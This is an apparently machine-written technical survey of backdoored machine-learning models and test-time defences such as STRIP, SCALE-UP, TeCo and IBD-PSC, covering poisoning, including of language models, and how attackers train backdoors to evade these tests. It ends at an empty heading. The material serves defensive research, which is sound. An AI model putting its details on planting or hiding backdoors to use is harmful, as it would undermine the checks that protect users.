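# Trapdoor injection and test-time input perturbation as defences against backdoored models, and why they do not reveal whether a backdoor exists

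## Backdoored models and the three things a defence can do

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model do something an attacker has chosen whenever a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as any other model of its kind. A trigger can be a patch of pixels, a word, a style of writing or an object in front of a camera. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies people correctly unless they wear a certain pair of black-framed glasses, in which case it classifies them as an administrator. Many researchers also call a backdoor a "trojan".

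Research on backdoored models has precursors going back to 2013, but most of it follows from BadNets, a 2017 project that showed a small visual mark could make a traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme for finding backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's results. Two families of defence are relevant to someone who has to deploy a model without knowing its history. Defences in the first family alter each incoming input in several ways and measure how the model's output changes. In the second, the defender plants either a weakness in the model as bait for attackers or a second backdoor whose trigger they know.

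### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds a small number of examples that pair the trigger with the label the attacker wants, and the model learns that association along with its real task. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed roughly the same as the training set grew. They pretrained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of it, yet the attack still worked. Poisoned examples can also look normal. In clean-label poisoning, each picture matches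 its label, so a person checking the data by eye would not remove it.

A malicious trainer controls more of the process. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a user who pays an outside party to train a model. That party chooses the data, the labels, the training settings and the loss function (the quantity that training drives down), and the user sees only the finished model. Gao and colleagues point out in their review that such a trainer can design the loss function so that the model learns to evade known defences.

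An attacker can also leave training alone and edit the model's weights, either in a published copy or in the memory of the machine that runs it. In one experiment that the review describes, changing 84 of 88 million bits gave an image classifier a backdoor, though the experimenters only worked out which bits to flip and did not carry out the attack on real memory. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports later attacks that need a single flipped bit. Such edits leave no trace in the training data, and an inspection before delivery will miss any that are made afterwards.

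### Why an accuracy test misses it

Guo and colleagues give two conditions for a successful backdoor. The model must score about as well on clean inputs as an untouched model would, and it must have a high attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs (those carrying the attacker's trigger) on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a small example on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Playing the attacker, they stamped a nine-pixel square into the bottom right corner of 600 training digits, relabelled all 600 as "7", and trained a classifier on the mixture. It read 98.86% of clean digits correctly. Of the digits that carried the square, it classified 99.86% as 7, whatever the digit really was. A clean model for the same task scored 98.62%, so a buyer comparing the two on test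 accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. (The size of the dose is a little uncertain. They give the training set as 50,000 digits, which would make the poison 1.2% of it, but then count 44,000 clean digits, and those figures do not add up.)

The accuracy test misses the backdoor because the test set contains no squares, so the rule in the model never fires and causes no errors. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, contrasts this with cruder sabotage of training data, which makes a model worse overall, so ordinary performance monitoring usually catches it.

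A tester could stamp every possible pattern on some digits and see what happens if the trigger is as small as this one. A three-by-three square fits into a 28-by-28 image in 676 places, and if each pixel is either black or white there are 512 patterns, which makes about 346,000 candidates. A five-by-five square gives about 19 billion. But the tester does not know that the trigger is small or square. Gao and colleagues assume the attacker can choose any shape, colour, position and size, including a cartoon figure blended over the whole picture.

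Papers differ in how they calculate ASR. Guo and colleagues exclude inputs that belong to the attacker's target class, while Abbasi and colleagues' formula includes all test inputs. Suppose the target class is the digit 7 and the test set has equal numbers of all ten digits. A perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% by the second method, because it labels every real 7 as a 7. A trigger that converts 40% of the other digits to 7s would score 40% by the first method and 46% by the second. The difference hardly matters when ASR is near 100%, but it does matter for claims that a defence has reduced ASR to almost zero.

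The MNIST square is an input-agnostic trigger, meaning it works on any input. An attacker can also train the model to respond to a source-specific trigger, which works only on inputs from classes the attacker has picked. For example, the glasses might unlock the system in photographs of staff but not of anyone else. Most published attacks and defences deal with input-agnostic triggers.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

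An adversarial example also makes a model misclassify an input, but it needs no backdoor. NIST describes it as an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model assigns it a class of the attacker's choice. The attacker searches a finished model for a weakness that is a by-product of ordinary training. An attacker with access to the weights follows the gradients, which show how changing each pixel would affect the output. An attacker without that access sends queries and learns from the answers, and fewer than a thousand queries are often enough.

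With a backdoor, by contrast, the attacker chooses the trigger first and then makes a model that responds to it. Gao and colleagues' review lists some practical advantages this gives the attacker. One trigger works on many inputs, whereas an adversarial example usually works only on the input it was made for. A trigger can also be a physical object that still works when the camera angle or the light changes.

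The line between the two attacks is less sharp than these definitions suggest. A universal adversarial patch is a single pattern that fools a model on most inputs, and attackers can find such patches in models that nobody has tampered with. The review calls it a "ghost" backdoor. But the attacker has to use whatever pattern the search finds, and the patch usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any tampering, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these much as if someone had planted them. NIST also cites a theoretical result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Whether a weakness counts as a backdoor therefore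 depends partly on who did what to the model, which a user who sees only inputs and outputs cannot observe directly.

### Three jobs

People use "defends against backdoors" to mean three different things. A method may flag a triggered input as it arrives (input-level detection), make triggers ineffective (neutralisation), or establish that a given model contains a backdoor (model-level detection).

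| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level detection | One input, and the model that is to process it | An alarm or a pass for that input | Queries to the running model and some clean inputs for setting a threshold; some methods also read the model's internals |
| Neutralisation | The model, or each input on its way in | A changed model, a cleaned input or a corrected answer | For repairing the model, its weights and usually clean data; for treating inputs, sometimes only queries |
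| Model-level detection | The whole model | A verdict or a score for the model | Queries or weights, usually clean data, and often other models whose status the defender knows; for some methods, the training data |

The access requirements in the last column rule out many defences, however accurate they are. A company that rents a model through an online interface can only query it. Someone who downloads a model has the weights too, but rarely the training data. Methods that search the training data for poison suit a user who collected data from outside and trained the model in-house. They don't help against a malicious trainer, who has no reason to hand over the poisoned examples. Even with the necessary access, a defender can find that a method takes too much computation. One model-level method in Gao and colleagues' review requires the defender to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored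 models for comparison before checking a single new one.

Researchers also evaluate these jobs with different metrics. For input-level detection, the STRIP paper (Gao et al.) uses two error rates. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs the detector wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs it wrongly lets through. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR. If a detector with an FRR and FAR of 1% each checks 100,000 clean inputs a day, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and it will miss one in every 100 triggered inputs on average.

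A user can measure the FRR with only clean inputs, but measuring the FAR requires triggered inputs, which a user with an unknown backdoor does not have. Researchers plant the backdoor themselves, so every published FAR is for a trigger they already knew. The FAR is undefined for a clean model, which has no triggered inputs.

Evaluating neutralisation requires the ASR and the accuracy on clean inputs, both measured before and after treatment. A method that brings the ASR to zero by ruining the model has achieved little. Here too, computing the ASR requires having the trigger. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods they studied reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the treated model is clean.

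Grading a model-level detector requires a collection of models. In TrojAI's challenge rounds, the evaluators prepared sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors that had to tell them apart. The programme began with detection alone and added removal as a separate aim in a second phase from 2022, partly because it is often impractical to discard an expensive model after a positive result.

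### Where the two families belong

In their 2020 review, Gao and colleagues sort defences into four classes by when the defender acts and whether the defender has first checked for signs of a backdoor.

Blind backdoor removal is applied without first checking whether the model has a backdoor. The standard example is fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, assuming that the backdoor depends on them, and then retrains the model a little to recover its accuracy. Offline inspection examines the training data or the model before deployment. Online inspection examines the incoming data or the model's behaviour while the model is in use. The fourth class, post backdoor removal, starts from a backdoor that an inspection has already found. The defender may, for instance, reconstruct the trigger and retrain the model on triggered inputs with correct labels. How well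 this works depends on how accurately the trigger is reconstructed. In one test on small colour images that the review cites, an imperfectly reconstructed trigger left an ASR of around 50% in the worst case.

According to the review, blind removal "does not differentiate the backdoored model from a clean model". This is part of the definition, so tuning would not change it. The procedure treats every model alike and returns a treated model each time. Any loss of accuracy therefore also affects clean models, which are probably the majority. This is one of the review's complaints about fine-pruning.

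Perturbation tests, the detectors of the first family, belong to online inspection of data. The best known, STRIP, blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the predicted class stays suspiciously constant. According to the review, it needs only queries and a set of clean data, with no access to weights or expertise in machine learning. A closely related method also perturbs each input but uses the model's answers differently. It runs noisy copies of the input through the model and returns the label that wins a majority vote. This is blind removal, because the method never decides whether the input or the model is suspect.

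The planted defences fit the scheme less neatly. A trapdoor is a weakness that the model's owner deliberately adds so that an attacker's search for adversarial examples drifts towards it and produces inputs the owner can recognise. Gao and colleagues leave trapdoors out of their four classes and discuss them among the beneficial uses of backdoors, next to watermarks that prove ownership of a model. This makes sense because a trapdoor catches adversarial examples, which exist whether or not the model has a hostile backdoor. A defender can instead plant a backdoor with a known trigger to override or help remove an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies this idea to language models that generate text. The paper is too recent for the review, but by the review's definition, a defender who uses such a method without first checking for a hostile backdoor is doing blind removal.

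Together, the two families cover the first two jobs, but neither is designed to determine whether a model has a backdoor. A user may still try to infer this from the results. Gao and colleagues do so in the STRIP paper, where they take a flagged input as a sign that the model is "very likely" backdoored as well. Another user may have a detector that has run for months without an alarm, or a treated model that no longer responds to any trigger tried on it. What can a user conclude about the model from a successful defence?

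## Running the superimposition test on incoming inputs

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", measures how sure a model remains about an image after the defender deliberately distorts it. Gao and colleagues built it for image classifiers. A user can run it with queries alone only if the model returns a probability for every class, because the calculation needs more than the predicted label.

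### Testing one input

For each incoming image, the defender does the following:

1. Make N copies of the image.
2. Draw N images at random from a held-out set of clean ones and superimpose a different one on each copy. The blend is a weighted sum of the two images' pixel values. Nobody needs to know the correct labels of the held-out images.
3. Run the N blends through the model, together with the original image, which still needs its ordinary prediction.
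4. Work out how uncertain the model is about each blend, and average the results into one score.
5. Flag the image if the score is at or below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the backdoored digit classifier described earlier, which labels any digit as a 7 if it has a small square in the corner. They blended a clean 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the classifier's labels varied widely. When they stamped the square on the same 8 and repeated the four blends, the classifier labelled all of them 7. They also tried 1,000 blends on each of three digits, and again the labels varied for the clean versions and stayed at 7 for the stamped ones.

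The output stays the same because of the attacker's training method. The 600 poisoned digits shared little besides the square and the label "7", so the classifier learned to output 7 whenever the square was present, regardless of the rest of the image. Superimposing a 5 changes the rest of the image but leaves the square visible in its corner. A clean 8 has no feature with that much influence, so superimposing a 5 can change the output.

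The test works only if the model can still recognise the trigger after blending and the trigger still takes effect on unfamiliar content. Weak triggers can become unrecognisable when blended, and source-specific triggers can have no effect on unfamiliar content. In a re-test, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) found that STRIP clearly separated triggered from clean inputs when the attack success rate was high, but not when the attacker had deliberately lowered it.

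### What the score measures

The score is based on Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If the model gives blend number n the probabilities y₁ to y_M over its M classes, then

H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i

and the score for the incoming image is the average over all blends:

H = (1/N) Σ H_n

H_n is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class. It is highest when every class is equally likely, at 3.32 bits for ten classes.

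The formula for H takes the blends one at a time and never compares their labels, although Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes across the blends. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), a speech version of STRIP, gives the same calculation as a single expression with a separate set of probabilities for each copy of the input, which makes the averaging easier to see.

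The difference matters in cases like the following, with four blends and a ten-class digit model. In the first two rows, the model spreads the remaining 0.1% of probability evenly over the other nine digits. The last column shows the entropy the defender would get by averaging the four sets of probabilities first. This entropy does respond to disagreement between blends.

| Labels of the four blends | Probabilities for each blend | STRIP's H | Entropy of the averaged probabilities |
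|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 99.9% for the label | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 5, 3, 0, 7 | 99.9% for the label | 0.015 | 2.01 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 60% for 7, 40% for 9 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5, 3, 0, 7 | 60% for the label, 40% for 8 | 0.97 | 2.17 |

STRIP can't distinguish the first row from the second because four confident answers score equally low whether they agree or all differ. It would therefore flag the second image as triggered, although its label changed with every blend. It would pass the third image, whose label never changed.

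The test relies on blending to make the model unsure about clean images, which it usually does. An 8 with a 5 on top belongs to no class the model learned, so the model tends to split its probability between classes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, clean images in one of the STRIP experiments had an average score of 0.97, about the uncertainty of a 60/40 split between two classes. On the MNIST digits, the average was only 0.196, about that of a 97/3 split. The digit classifier was still fairly confident about most blends, so STRIP had a much smaller gap in scores for telling clean images from triggered ones.

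The test also depends on the model being confident about triggered inputs. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes an experiment with strongly regularised models, which were restrained from fitting their training data too closely and were not very confident about any input. Clean and triggered inputs both scored high, and no threshold caught the triggered ones without also catching clean ones. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they replaced their eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with a two-layer one that was only about 70% accurate. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR rose from zero to 0.6%.

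### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

The user chooses an acceptable FRR and then derives the threshold from clean inputs. In the STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues score a batch of clean images, take the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assume that the scores follow a normal curve. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the curve's first percentile, which lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. One CIFAR-10 model had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold is

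0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

They give 0.28, and rounding in the mean and the standard deviation could account for the gap. The calculation uses no triggered inputs, so a user can do it for a model whose trigger is unknown or that has no trigger. The user has to repeat it for every model. A second CIFAR-10 model, with a different trigger, had a threshold of 0.38.

The normal curve fits poorly near zero because it extends to negative values, which entropy cannot take. For the MNIST model with the square trigger, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074, so zero is only 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. The calculated threshold therefore reaches zero at an FRR of about 0.4%. Any lower FRR gives a negative threshold, and the detector then flags no inputs. Gao and colleagues had this problem when they tried an FRR of 0.05%.

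*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) later extended STRIP to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA, which avoids the problem by using ranks. The method sorts the scores of 2,000 clean inputs and, for an FRR of 1%, uses the 20th lowest as the threshold. The FRR on new inputs will still differ somewhat from the target, but it should fall between about 0.6% and 1.5% in 95% of calibrations. With only 100 clean inputs, the threshold is the lowest score and the range is 0.03% to 3.6%. These ranges assume that the clean inputs resemble those the model will receive in use.

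Published software doesn't always follow either procedure. In the *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* module of Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used open-source library, STRIP uses 20 blends by default and has a setting of 0.01 called "false acceptance rate". According to the library's *poison mitigation* documentation, the calibration function receives only validation data. Nobody can fix a FAR without triggered inputs, so the setting presumably controls the FRR. A user who takes the name literally will believe that at most 1% of triggered inputs can get through. The library can also make the model abstain by returning zero for every class. Software that picks the class with the highest value may then select the first class on the list.

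The *detection_infer.strip* script in BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, uses another rule. It records the lowest and highest scores among the clean samples and treats any input scoring outside that range as triggered. The FRR then depends on the number of clean samples, n. A new clean input falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is about 2% for 100 samples and 0.1% for 2,000. One clean sample with an unusually low score also lowers the threshold for every later input. In one of the STRIP-ViTA text experiments, a few clean inputs with extremely low scores led to a high FAR for some triggers when the FRR was 1% or less.

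### Results on images

The main STRIP results date from 2019 and come from small networks with backdoors planted for the experiments. STRIP used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each combination of dataset and trigger, it tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. The table gives the results at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%.

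| Dataset and trigger | Mean score of clean images | Standard deviation | Threshold | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart over the whole image | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1% in these tests, but their own figure for the square trigger on MNIST is 1.85%, or 37 missed digits out of 2,000. An FRR of 2% still left a FAR of 1.1%, and the FAR fell below 1%, to 0.75%, only at an FRR of 3%. The abstract more carefully puts the "overall" FAR at less than 1%, which is true of the average. Elsewhere they give the average as 0.46%, which is 1.85% divided by four, but the table has five rows, which would make it 0.37%.

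MNIST was the hardest case, probably because clean digits also have low scores. A triggered digit is flagged at the threshold of 0.026 only if the classifier stays about 99.7% confident on the average blend, assuming the remaining probability goes to one other class. At the CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.28, about 95% confidence is enough.

On CIFAR-10, the scores of triggered and clean images were far apart. With the small patch, the highest score of any triggered image was below 0.00000001 and the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029, so any threshold between them would have made no errors. A user without triggered images can't see that gap and has to accept some false alarms to guard against misses. The zeros in the table also have a margin of error, since finding no misses among 2,000 images is compatible with a true FAR of up to about 0.15%.

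The FAR can overstate how often attacks succeed, because it counts every triggered image that STRIP misses, even if the trigger no longer works. When Gao and colleagues examined triggered CIFAR-10 images that STRIP had missed, they found that the model did not assign most of them to the attacker's class.

The pictures used for blending can come from an unrelated dataset. In the STRIP-ViTA paper, Gao and colleagues blended traffic signs into CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-10 photographs into traffic signs, and the FAR was zero both ways, though the user still needs relevant clean images to set the threshold. They also tested a backdoored model published by another research group, the only image model in the paper that they had not backdoored themselves. Its trigger was white, two by two pixels, and had an ASR of 97.44%. STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered inputs at an FRR of 3% and 5.95% at an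 FRR of 5%, by far the worst image result in the paper. Triggers that failed to work could account for at most about 2.6 percentage points of those misses. Gao and colleagues nevertheless claim in the abstract that the FRR and FAR are "always" zero for vision tasks.

### How many blends to use, and what they cost

More blends make the score steadier but take more computation. For a given image, the score varies with the pictures randomly chosen for blending. With N blends, the variance from this source is proportional to 1/N, so ten blends remove 90% of the variance of a single blend and 100 remove 99%. The remaining spread comes from real differences between images, which more blends do not reduce.

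Gao and colleagues use this to choose N without triggered inputs. The user raises N step by step, calculates the standard deviation of the clean scores each time, and stops when it barely changes. On GTSRB this gave an N of about ten. When they checked that choice against triggered images, every triggered image already scored below every clean one. The rule doesn't guarantee this separation, because a model's clean scores can be stable and still overlap with those of triggered inputs.

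Gao and colleagues timed the test on the same traffic-sign network, using a free cloud GPU. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds. Creating ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and running them through the network took 6.025, so the test added about 6.1 milliseconds. This brought the total to 10.8 milliseconds, or 2.3 times the original. They call this 1.32 times longer than the original inference time, but 1.32 is the ratio of the added time to the original time.

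The total is less than eleven times the original because a GPU can process many small images at once. Someone who pays per query doesn't get that saving. Each incoming image requires 11 queries with ten blends, and 101 with the 100 blends used in the main experiments. Running the blends in parallel on several copies of the model, as Gao and colleagues suggest, would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

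### Text and speech

STRIP-ViTA replaces words in a text, because texts can't be superimposed the way images can. For each copy of an incoming text, the defender draws another text from a clean held-out set and ranks its words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in others. The defender then overwrites randomly chosen words in the copy with the highest-ranked words until 70% of the copy has changed. The rest of the procedure, including the entropy formula, stays the same.

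Gao and colleagues tried this on 100-word film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative, and on 150-word consumer complaints in ten categories. The trigger for the reviews was a set of seven words, including "jerky" and "radiant", at fixed positions. Overwriting 70 of 100 words leaves about two of the seven in place on average and removes all seven in only about 7% of copies. A single trigger word would disappear from 70% of copies, presumably changing the prediction. When they varied the trigger in the complaints from one word to 15, the FAR tended to fall as the trigger grew. But the one-word trigger also had an ASR of only about 70%, so the better survival of longer triggers may not fully explain the trend.

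A task with only two classes needs a further adjustment. If the incoming review is positive and the replacement words come from another positive review, the model's prediction will probably stay confident. STRIP-ViTA therefore gets the model's prediction first and takes replacement words only from texts of the class opposite to the predicted one. At an FRR of 3%, this cut the FAR on film reviews from 10.3% to 2.05%.

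For audio, the defender adds a random clean recording to each copy, much as with images. The task was to recognise spoken digits in one-second recordings, and the trigger was a burst of random noise. The table shows how the FAR, which counts every triggered input that passed, changes with the FRR. An LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word, and a convolutional network detects patterns in short stretches of text.

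| Task and model | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM, words from either class | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, network reading the waveform | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
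| Spoken digits, network reading a spectrogram | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

These results are much weaker than those for images. At an FRR of 1%, the setting of the main image tests, between 6% and 20% of triggered inputs got through even with the better method for reviews. The abstract's average FAR of 1.1% for text, at an FRR of 3%, is the mean of 2.05% and 0.15%. It leaves out the 3.50% for complaints with the LSTM, which would raise the mean to 1.9%. The abstract's 3.55% for audio comes from the waveform network alone, after the researchers removed triggered inputs on which the attack failed. Without this correction, the result is 5.30%. The correction is fair when counting successful attacks, but the image figures above don't include it.

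The settling rule for N gave 20 replacements for text and ten for audio. With those settings, the test took 49.3 milliseconds on film reviews, compared with 11.8 for an ordinary prediction. It took 117.8 milliseconds on complaints, compared with 83.6 for an ordinary prediction, and 2.6 on speech, compared with 1.6.

Xin and Lv changed the way STRIP adds sound, in work first published in 2024. If the defender simply adds two recordings together, a loud one can drown a quiet command and a quiet one may hardly disturb a loud command. They multiply the added recording by a factor α, chosen so that the ratio of the command's energy to that of the added sound is the same every time:

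α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) Σp²))

Here x is the incoming recording, p is the recording to be added, and q is the ratio of their energies in decibels after p is scaled. The paper sets q to 10, which gives the incoming recording ten times the energy of the added one. If the two recordings start with equal energy, α is about 0.32.

They tested two networks on two sets of spoken commands, with three kinds of trigger: random noise, environmental noise and a high-pitched pulse. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR ranged from 0% to 16.1%, depending mostly on the network. The test missed at most 1.5% of triggered recordings on the convolutional network, but between 2.9% and 16.1% on an LSTM with an attention mechanism. Raising the FRR to 5% brought that 16.1% down to 6.5%, but when the LSTM was trained on the other set of commands, the test still missed 10% of recordings with environmental noise as the trigger.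 Every backdoor had an ASR above 99%, so weak triggers do not explain the difference.

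## Choosing a perturbation for other data and for repair

STRIP needs class probabilities and a set of clean images to blend with the input. Other tests perturb the input differently, and several need only the predicted label. Each test depends on a regularity that researchers observed in backdoored models. These regularities differ, so one test may easily detect a trigger that another misses.

Many of the papers report AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC covers all thresholds, so users can't tell from a high value where to set the threshold.

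### Image tests that need only labels

The cheapest disturbance is to brighten the whole image. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cap the results at the maximum, and run the five copies through the model. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

Here C(x) is the label the model gives to image x. An image that keeps its label in four of the five copies scores 0.8, and the user flags any image that scores above a chosen threshold. Five copies allow only six different scores, so the user can't adjust the false rejection rate very finely.

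The idea came from earlier work that found that brightening a trigger does not weaken it. Defenders don't know where the trigger is, so they brighten the whole image. In the SCALE-UP paper, Guo and colleagues also prove that brightened triggered images keep the attacker's label, but they treat the network as a simpler kind of model, and their result applies as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones, which is more than most attackers poison. The experiments are better evidence. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the AUROC was still above 0.95 for triggered images that fooled the model.

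Because pixel values are capped, brightening an image by a factor of 11 turns every pixel above one eleventh of the maximum white. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a white trigger can then blend into its surroundings, while a clean image that is mostly black and white barely changes and so looks suspicious. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a brightening test would probably flag many clean ones.

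False alarms are also more common in some classes than in others. When Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 19% to 29% of clean images outside the attacker's target class and 54% to 94% of those inside it. A user could lose most of the legitimate images in one class. One version of SCALE-UP uses 100 clean images per class to correct for each class's usual score, but in the original paper's CIFAR-10 tests this raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933.

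Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced TeCo in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They noticed that a clean image tends to withstand all common kinds of corruption about equally well, whereas a trigger may withstand some kinds and fail under even mild forms of others. TeCo applies 15 standard corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. For each corruption, it records the lowest strength at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score suggests that the image contains a trigger.

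If a clean image changes label at strength 3 under eight corruptions and at strength 2 under the other seven, its TeCo score is 0.5. A triggered image that keeps its label at every strength under eight corruptions and changes at strength 1 under the other seven scores 2.5. But if a trigger survived all 15 corruptions, every entry would be 6 and the score would be zero, the lowest possible. TeCo would let that image through, although STRIP and SCALE-UP treat that kind of stability as the sign of a trigger.

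TeCo needs no clean data to calculate the score, but a user without clean data has to guess the threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 1 for every attack, and the test classified about 79% of images correctly on average. The worst result was 65%, for convolutional networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. TeCo's average AUROC for the same kind of network and data was 0.97, so the scores separated clean and triggered images well, and the low accuracy came from a badly placed threshold.

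Both tests use ready-made perturbations. Xue, Wu and colleagues instead compute one for the model being tested in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). They use 300 clean images to derive a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that changes the model's label for most images. They add it to each incoming image and flag the image if its label stays the same. This takes one extra query per image, but building the pattern normally requires the model's gradients.

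The defender has to compute the pattern from clean images. If the defender computed a separate perturbation for each incoming image, the search would move a triggered image away from the attacker's class, most effectively by damaging the trigger. The label would then change, and the image would pass as clean. In the experiments, one such image-specific method caught as few as 65% of triggered images.

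With the universal pattern, the test detected at least 99.6% of triggered images on each of three datasets. But it wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 10.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on traffic signs. The user has no threshold to adjust, because the false rejection rate is the share of clean images on which the pattern fails to fool the model. The pattern would also fail on some images if the model were clean, so a flagged image doesn't imply that the model is backdoored, although Xue and colleagues write that it does.

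An attacker who knows the test can train a backdoor to evade it. In the SCALE-UP experiments, Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor that responds to its trigger only at normal brightness, and the test's AUROC fell to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Small amounts of random noise disabled much of that backdoor, so evading the test had made the trigger more fragile.

Liu and colleagues report a similar trade-off for TeCo, but their figures are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the mildest version of their evasive training cut the attack success rate of a patch trigger from 95% to 30%. For a faint trigger that differs from image to image, the same training reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack success rate fell only from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy fell by three points. The same evasion failed on two other datasets, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91.

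### Changing the model instead of the image

A user who has the weights can perturb the model instead of the image. IBD-PSC does this through the batch-normalisation layers found in many image networks. Such a layer standardises its inputs, multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes the output 1.5 times as large, and unlike a pixel value, the output has no maximum.

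The defender prepares the altered models once and then uses them for every image:

1. Amplify the last batch-normalisation layer, then the last two, and so on, until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of labelled clean images. Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five altered models, with the last k, k+1, k+2, k+3 and k+4 layers amplified.
3. For each incoming image, take the original model's label and average the five altered models' confidence in that label.
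4. Flag the image if the average is above 0.9.

As a formula, the score is

PSC(x) = (1/5) Σ pᵢ(y′ | x)

where y′ is the original model's label and pᵢ is the probability that altered model i gives it. Hou and colleagues used 100 clean images and the same settings for every attack and dataset.

They also argue theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a backdoored network assigns every input to the attacker's class once its internal values become large enough. Clean images from other classes therefore change label, while triggered images stay in the attacker's class. This does not explain why clean images of the attacker's class would change label, although in practice most of them did. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged only 0.2% of clean images in that class. But with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, it flagged 69% of them,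 compared with 8% of clean images in other classes.

The method held up fairly well when attackers trained the model to keep classifying clean images correctly after amplification. The AUROC was above 0.93 in 11 of 12 tests and 0.82 in the other. According to Hou and colleagues, this is mainly because the defender chooses which layers to amplify separately for each model, and those layers usually differ from the ones the attacker trained against. Language models mostly use a different kind of normalisation, so the method can't be applied to them without changes.

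On a clean model, amplification lowered confidence in clean and stamped images at almost the same rate, as did brightening in the SCALE-UP experiments. But neither paper proposes using its test to check a model for a backdoor. Both warn that the test only filters inputs and leaves the backdoor in place, and Hou and colleagues add that it can't recover the trigger or the correct label.

### Text classifiers

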